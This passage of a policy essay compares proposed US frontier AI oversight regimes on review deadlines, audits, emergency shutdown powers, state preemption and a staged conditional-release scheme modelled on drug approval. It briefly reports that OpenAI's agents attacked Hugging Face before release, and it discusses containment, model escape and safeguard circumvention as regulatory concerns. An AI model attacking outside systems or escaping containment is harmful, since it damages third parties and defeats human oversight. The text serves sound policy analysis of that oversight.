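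Each review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay while officials gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. De Mooy does not say whether officials could order one delay after another. If they could, her maximum period would do little to limit the total delay. Officials who failed to publish their reports would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the scheme unless Congress renewed it.

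*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give the government more power. It covers companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks, covering risks such as weapons, hacking and loss of control. Government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies, with a standing team like those the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks.

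The blueprint gives the examiners no deadline. If a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer must halt further development or deployment until they settle the dispute. In practice, the developer is refused by default, with no time limit, much as makers of new chemicals are.

ARI's emergency orders have the opposite default. If the standards did not cover an imminent threat, named senior officials could halt work on a model or recall one already in use. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would also lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. Under this rule, the Commerce Department would have had to go to court by June 15 to keep the controls it imposed on Anthropic on June 12. But a regulator might be able to avoid court by calling its objection a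 dispute over safeguards, which has no time limit.

ARI rejects safe harbors for firms that pass an examination, so passing would never create immunity or a presumption against liability. It does promise that the government would not penalize a developer "for a truthful disclosure alone," and it protects firms that in good faith correct errors in their own filings. The word "alone" apparently leaves the regulator free to act on any fault the disclosure reveals.

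### The Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft that U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would rely on private auditors licensed by CAISI. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one within a year of enactment and undergo an audit every six months. The auditor would judge whether the company followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough.

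The draft sets no deadline for reviewing a model because developers would not need permission to release one. They would only have to publish a report on the model's risks by the day of release. Most of the draft's deadlines apply to companies and auditors. For example, an auditor that discovers an earlier favorable finding no longer holds must tell CAISI within seven days, and the developer must respond within seven more. CAISI has no deadline for acting on either message.

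The draft also sets no date by which CAISI must license the first auditor. If licensing ran late, developers could not legally hire an auditor and would face the same problem as European companies that had to meet rules before the standards existed.

The government's firmest promises in the draft concern capacity and protection. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, nearly seven times the $15 million budget that Sexton called too small, and let the center charge developers and auditors fees. In June the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

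Information that companies give CAISI would be exempt from public records requests, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the activity it describes. This protection would be stronger than any that frontier developers have under current law, but its limits are unclear. The clause covers information a company provides under CAISI's listed duties, which include receiving audit results and referring problems to the attorney general. A company could argue that the government may not act on what it told an auditor, while prosecutors could point to the referral power. The draft also lets state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue over violations.

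Companies would have to report more than they do now. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the draft with state laws, notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm. Loss of control of a model would be enough, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this the best federal framework yet proposed, largely because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules. He contrasts it with California's law, under which xAI can comply by publishing a bare-bones framework. But he finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's safeguards inadequate. CAISI could penalize a company for refusing to hand over records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice.

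In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The promise of a single set of rules is valuable to developers. Bullock thinks courts would apply this ban to more than the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that it would block stronger laws that states might otherwise pass by 2029. He therefore concludes that the draft as written would do more harm than good. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would also override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking.

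CAISI's new powers and the reporting duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The first audit would be due at the end of year one, leaving time for only about four. In Scholz's model, cooperation depends on both sides expecting to meet again, and a scheme that may end after four audits weakens that expectation. ARI's version would run for nine years.

| What the government would promise | De Mooy | ARI | House draft |
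|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Public threshold as a first screen | Computing and spending thresholds, which the regulator reviews on a fixed cycle | Computing and revenue thresholds, with yearly advice on updating them |
| Time | Maximum period, then release | Emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court; no limit on disputes over safeguards | None, since developers need no permission |
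| Challenge | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority | Court review of emergency orders | Penalties only through a court |
| Protection | Not a main concern | No penalty for truthful disclosure alone; no safe harbor | Confidentiality and limits on regulatory use |
| Capacity | Not a main concern | Dedicated funding and hiring powers; permanent government examiners | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees |

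Six members of Congress, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill would put an under secretary of commerce in charge of writing the rules and licensing auditors. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

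Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill that month (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). In November, three House members released only an outline of another bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law, which suggests that the lighter federal proposals have better prospects.

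### How far does the drug comparison hold?

Bullock writes that in 2026 senior officials considered an FDA-style licensing system for AI models. The FDA has the longest available record of working with deadlines and conditional approvals, but AI models differ from drugs in ways that affect almost every obligation between regulators and developers.

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain an AI model, give it new tools or let it work with other models. The House draft would require a new risk report after any "substantial modification," and an approval could list permitted changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices that contain AI. Listing changes in advance suits planned retraining, but it works poorly for groups of agents that share memory and call on outside services, because the danger may come from a combination that no one reviewed. Drug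 regulators face a milder version of this problem when patients take several medicines at once.

A company can stop shipping a drug, but ARI's power to recall a dangerous model would not work once people had downloaded its weights. The House draft counts releasing the weights as a substantial modification, but would require the developer only to publish a report.

Tests of AI models are also less settled than drug trials. A trial compares similar groups of patients on an outcome that the company and the FDA can agree on beforehand. If a model fails to help a tester build a weapon, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way. Some users will also look for ways to make the model dangerous, which patients rarely do with a medicine.

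The House draft would have auditors decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The FDA applies a similar test to drugs, but it can estimate benefits and risks from trial results. Auditors would have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

With so few developers, the regulator depends more on each one. If CAISI recovered a $100 million budget in equal fees from six companies, each would pay about $17 million, and losing one would cost it a sixth of its income. ARI would cap the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from any one developer. An auditor whose only clients were six equal-sized developers would get 17 percent from each and could not meet a 10 percent cap, so ARI wants the cap to depend on the size of the market. It would also route fees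 through a fund that the regulator runs, and rotate the examiners. But a regulator with six firms can know each of them far better than the FDA knows hundreds of drug companies.

A review delay takes up a larger share of an AI model's useful life than of a drug's. If a model leads its rivals for six months and a drug sells for twelve years before cheaper copies arrive, a 30-day review takes up about 17 percent of the model's lead but less than 1 percent of the drug's time on the market. If a rival launches during those 30 days, the developer may lose the lead altogether. Deadlines therefore matter more to AI developers than to drug companies, and officials who delay one company's model, whether or not they mean to, give its competitors a large advantage.

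An AI model can do harm before its release, whereas a drug in a laboratory endangers few people outside it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before the main model involved had been publicly released, so a review that began when the company was ready to launch would have come too late. ARI therefore counts internal use as deployment. The House draft defines deployment as giving a model to others, although it requires developers to manage the risks of internal use. The FDA's closest equivalent to such an early check is its 30-day review before a drug's first trial in people, which comes years before approval.

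### Staged release as conditional approval

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to trusted partners and then to the public, neither the company nor the government had published what evidence was needed from the first stage. A conditional approval would state that requirement. The developer could release the model immediately to a limited group, or with limited functions, in return for providing the specified evidence by a set date.

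The table sketches one such scheme, which combines features of the American proposals with features of drug law. The day counts are illustrative.

| Stage | What the developer promises | What the regulator promises | If the regulator misses its deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Notice, a containment plan and prompt reports of any escape | Any objection within 14 days, with reasons | Internal use may begin |
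| Release to named partners | Its test results, and a version with reduced safeguards for government testers | A decision within 30 days, and written criteria for the next stage | Partners may start |
| Public access through the developer's servers | Monitoring, incident reports and follow-up tests by fixed dates | A decision within 30 days of receiving the partners' results | Release under the conditions already agreed |
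| Downloadable weights | Evidence from the earlier stages, and tests with the safeguards removed | A decision within 90 days, with reasons | No release; the developer can ask a court to order a decision |

The default changes at the last stage because the regulator cannot undo a release of weights. Open-source developers would correctly object that this rule burdens them most. A legislature could exempt models well below the frontier, since a 90-day review of every open model would overwhelm any staff the regulator is likely to have.

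The follow-up tests would serve the same purpose as a drug's confirmatory study, and experience with drugs suggests that the developer should start them before public release. Evidence would arrive faster than it does for most drugs, because a popular model gets millions of uses within days. Regulators would learn most about common failures, such as users getting around a safeguard.

A quiet period would prove much less about rare disasters. If serious incidents happen at random at a steady rate of λ per day, the chance of seeing none in T days is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5 percent gives about 3/T as the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. After 90 days without an incident, the true rate could be as high as one every 30 days. To rule out more than one a year with the same confidence, the regulator would have to wait about three years, by which time the developer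 would probably have replaced the model. Conditional release can therefore support a decision about everyday misuse, but a regulator worried about a catastrophe would have to rely on tests before release.

Permission could expire after a year unless the developer renewed it, as European conditional approvals do, or lapse if the developer missed the date for its follow-up tests. If an auditor warned that an earlier finding no longer held, the regulator could review the permission immediately, and the House draft's seven-day reporting rule would suit such warnings. For urgent dangers, officials could follow ARI's procedure of suspending permission first and going to court within 72 hours. The regulator would also need a deadline for its final decision, to avoid a repeat of the Makena delay.

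In return, the regulator could promise not to add conditions unless it had new evidence of risk, as the FDA does when it agrees to a trial design. A statute would have to bind the other agencies too.

Customers would also need protection, as the June shutdown of Anthropic's models showed. The more customers depend on a conditionally approved model, the harder it becomes for officials to withdraw it. Requiring developers to keep an older, fully approved model available would reduce the disruption and make the threat of suspension more credible. Officials would also have to stop companies from presenting conditional approval as proof of safety. De Mooy expects companies to want to say their models passed the government's review.

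### Certainty, caution and discretion

Developers have a good argument that certainty is different from leniency. A company can plan around a strict rule it knows in advance, while a mild but unpredictable one can disrupt a launch at the last minute. Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, promises them "clear rules of the road," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, ARI notes, so the leading companies are not simply asking to be left alone. The argument for certainty is weaker as a case for immunity, since a company can know exactly when regulators will give it an answer and still be liable for harm its model causes.

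Developers have also sought protection through a narrow antitrust waiver, so that competitors could discuss safety without risking a collusion lawsuit. There is a precedent in a 2015 law that shields companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats, which the House draft would extend, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A waiver for sharing details of a containment failure would be a modest step from there. One that let companies agree to postpone launches would be much riskier, because an agreement among rivals to hold back products can also raise prices. A common review period set by law would remove some of the need for such agreements, since every developer would have to wait.

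Safety advocates distrust review deadlines because developers know far more about their models than reviewers do. If a developer may release its model when the deadline passes without a decision, it gains by submitting a confusing or incomplete application and waiting. The FDA addresses this by refusing incomplete applications, but an AI regulator would first have to define a complete one, and the tests it should include are still changing. In September, ARI (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups in asking Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment.

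They object to blanket safe harbors because of the same weakness in the tests. If passing an audit protected a company from lawsuits, no company would have to do more than pass an immature test. ARI is especially worried about giving auditors immunity for their own negligence, and would allow them some protection only while government examiners were checking the same risks. This is a strong argument against immunity for passing a review, but a much weaker one against reducing the penalty for a company that reports its own fault. ARI's promise about truthful disclosure goes partway toward such a reduction.

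Security officials can argue that the most serious danger may be one that nobody thought to list. Bullock writes that a vulnerability in Anthropic's Fable model apparently surprised the government in June, and that officials had to improvise with export controls. Explaining a decision could reveal the vulnerability, or how the government learned of it. The bill that members of Congress introduced in July would give emergency shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Discretion can also help a company, since it let officials clear GPT-5.6 in twelve days without a formal procedure.

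This is a good argument for letting officials act first, but not for letting them avoid explaining themselves afterward. American judges already examine classified evidence in private in some national security cases, so secrecy need not rule out ARI's 72-hour rule. Bullock adds that if officials invent a program case by case, without money or structure from Congress, it will be less effective as well as less legitimate. Emergency powers also depend on someone recognizing the emergency, but according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, recent California and federal proposals would allow shutdowns without defining what evidence should trigger them.

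### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a small chance of disaster, but much of it depends on questions that evidence could answer.

One open question is how long a competent review takes. If CAISI's testers usually find serious problems in the first two weeks, a 30-day limit would sacrifice little safety, and the case against time limits would be much weaker. If the worst findings tend to come in the sixth week, letting developers release a model when the limit expires would be dangerous however well Congress funded the office. CAISI's records of its first forty or so assessments might show which is closer to true, but De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told the center in June to stop publishing its assessments.

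Officials and developers also disagree about how often rules written in advance would miss a real danger. Someone with clearance could check this by comparing the government's reasons for intervening on the three Anthropic and OpenAI models with the public criteria that De Mooy recommends. If those criteria would have flagged all three, officials would seem to have less need for open-ended discretion. Three cases are too few to settle the question, though, and the comparison would leave out any model that both the criteria and the officials missed.

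The House draft assumes that enough qualified auditors could be ready within a year. ARI thinks that no healthy market for them exists and that one may never emerge, so it wants the government to do all the examining at first. Virginia's legislators considered licensing such auditors in 2026 but settled for a study, FPF reports. A pilot in which government examiners and private auditors separately assessed the same model would show how often they agreed, and whether auditors chosen by the developer were more lenient.

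The dispute over state laws depends partly on whether federal officials would use the powers Congress gave them. Bullock believes the Commerce Department could run an auditing program far better than Illinois could, but notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been skeptical of AI safety concerns. An enforced state law may protect the public better than a stronger federal law that officials neglect. Congress could reduce that risk by suspending state laws only after the federal rules and auditors were in place. State rules would then stay in force if the department ran late, giving developers that wanted a single national standard a reason to press it to finish.
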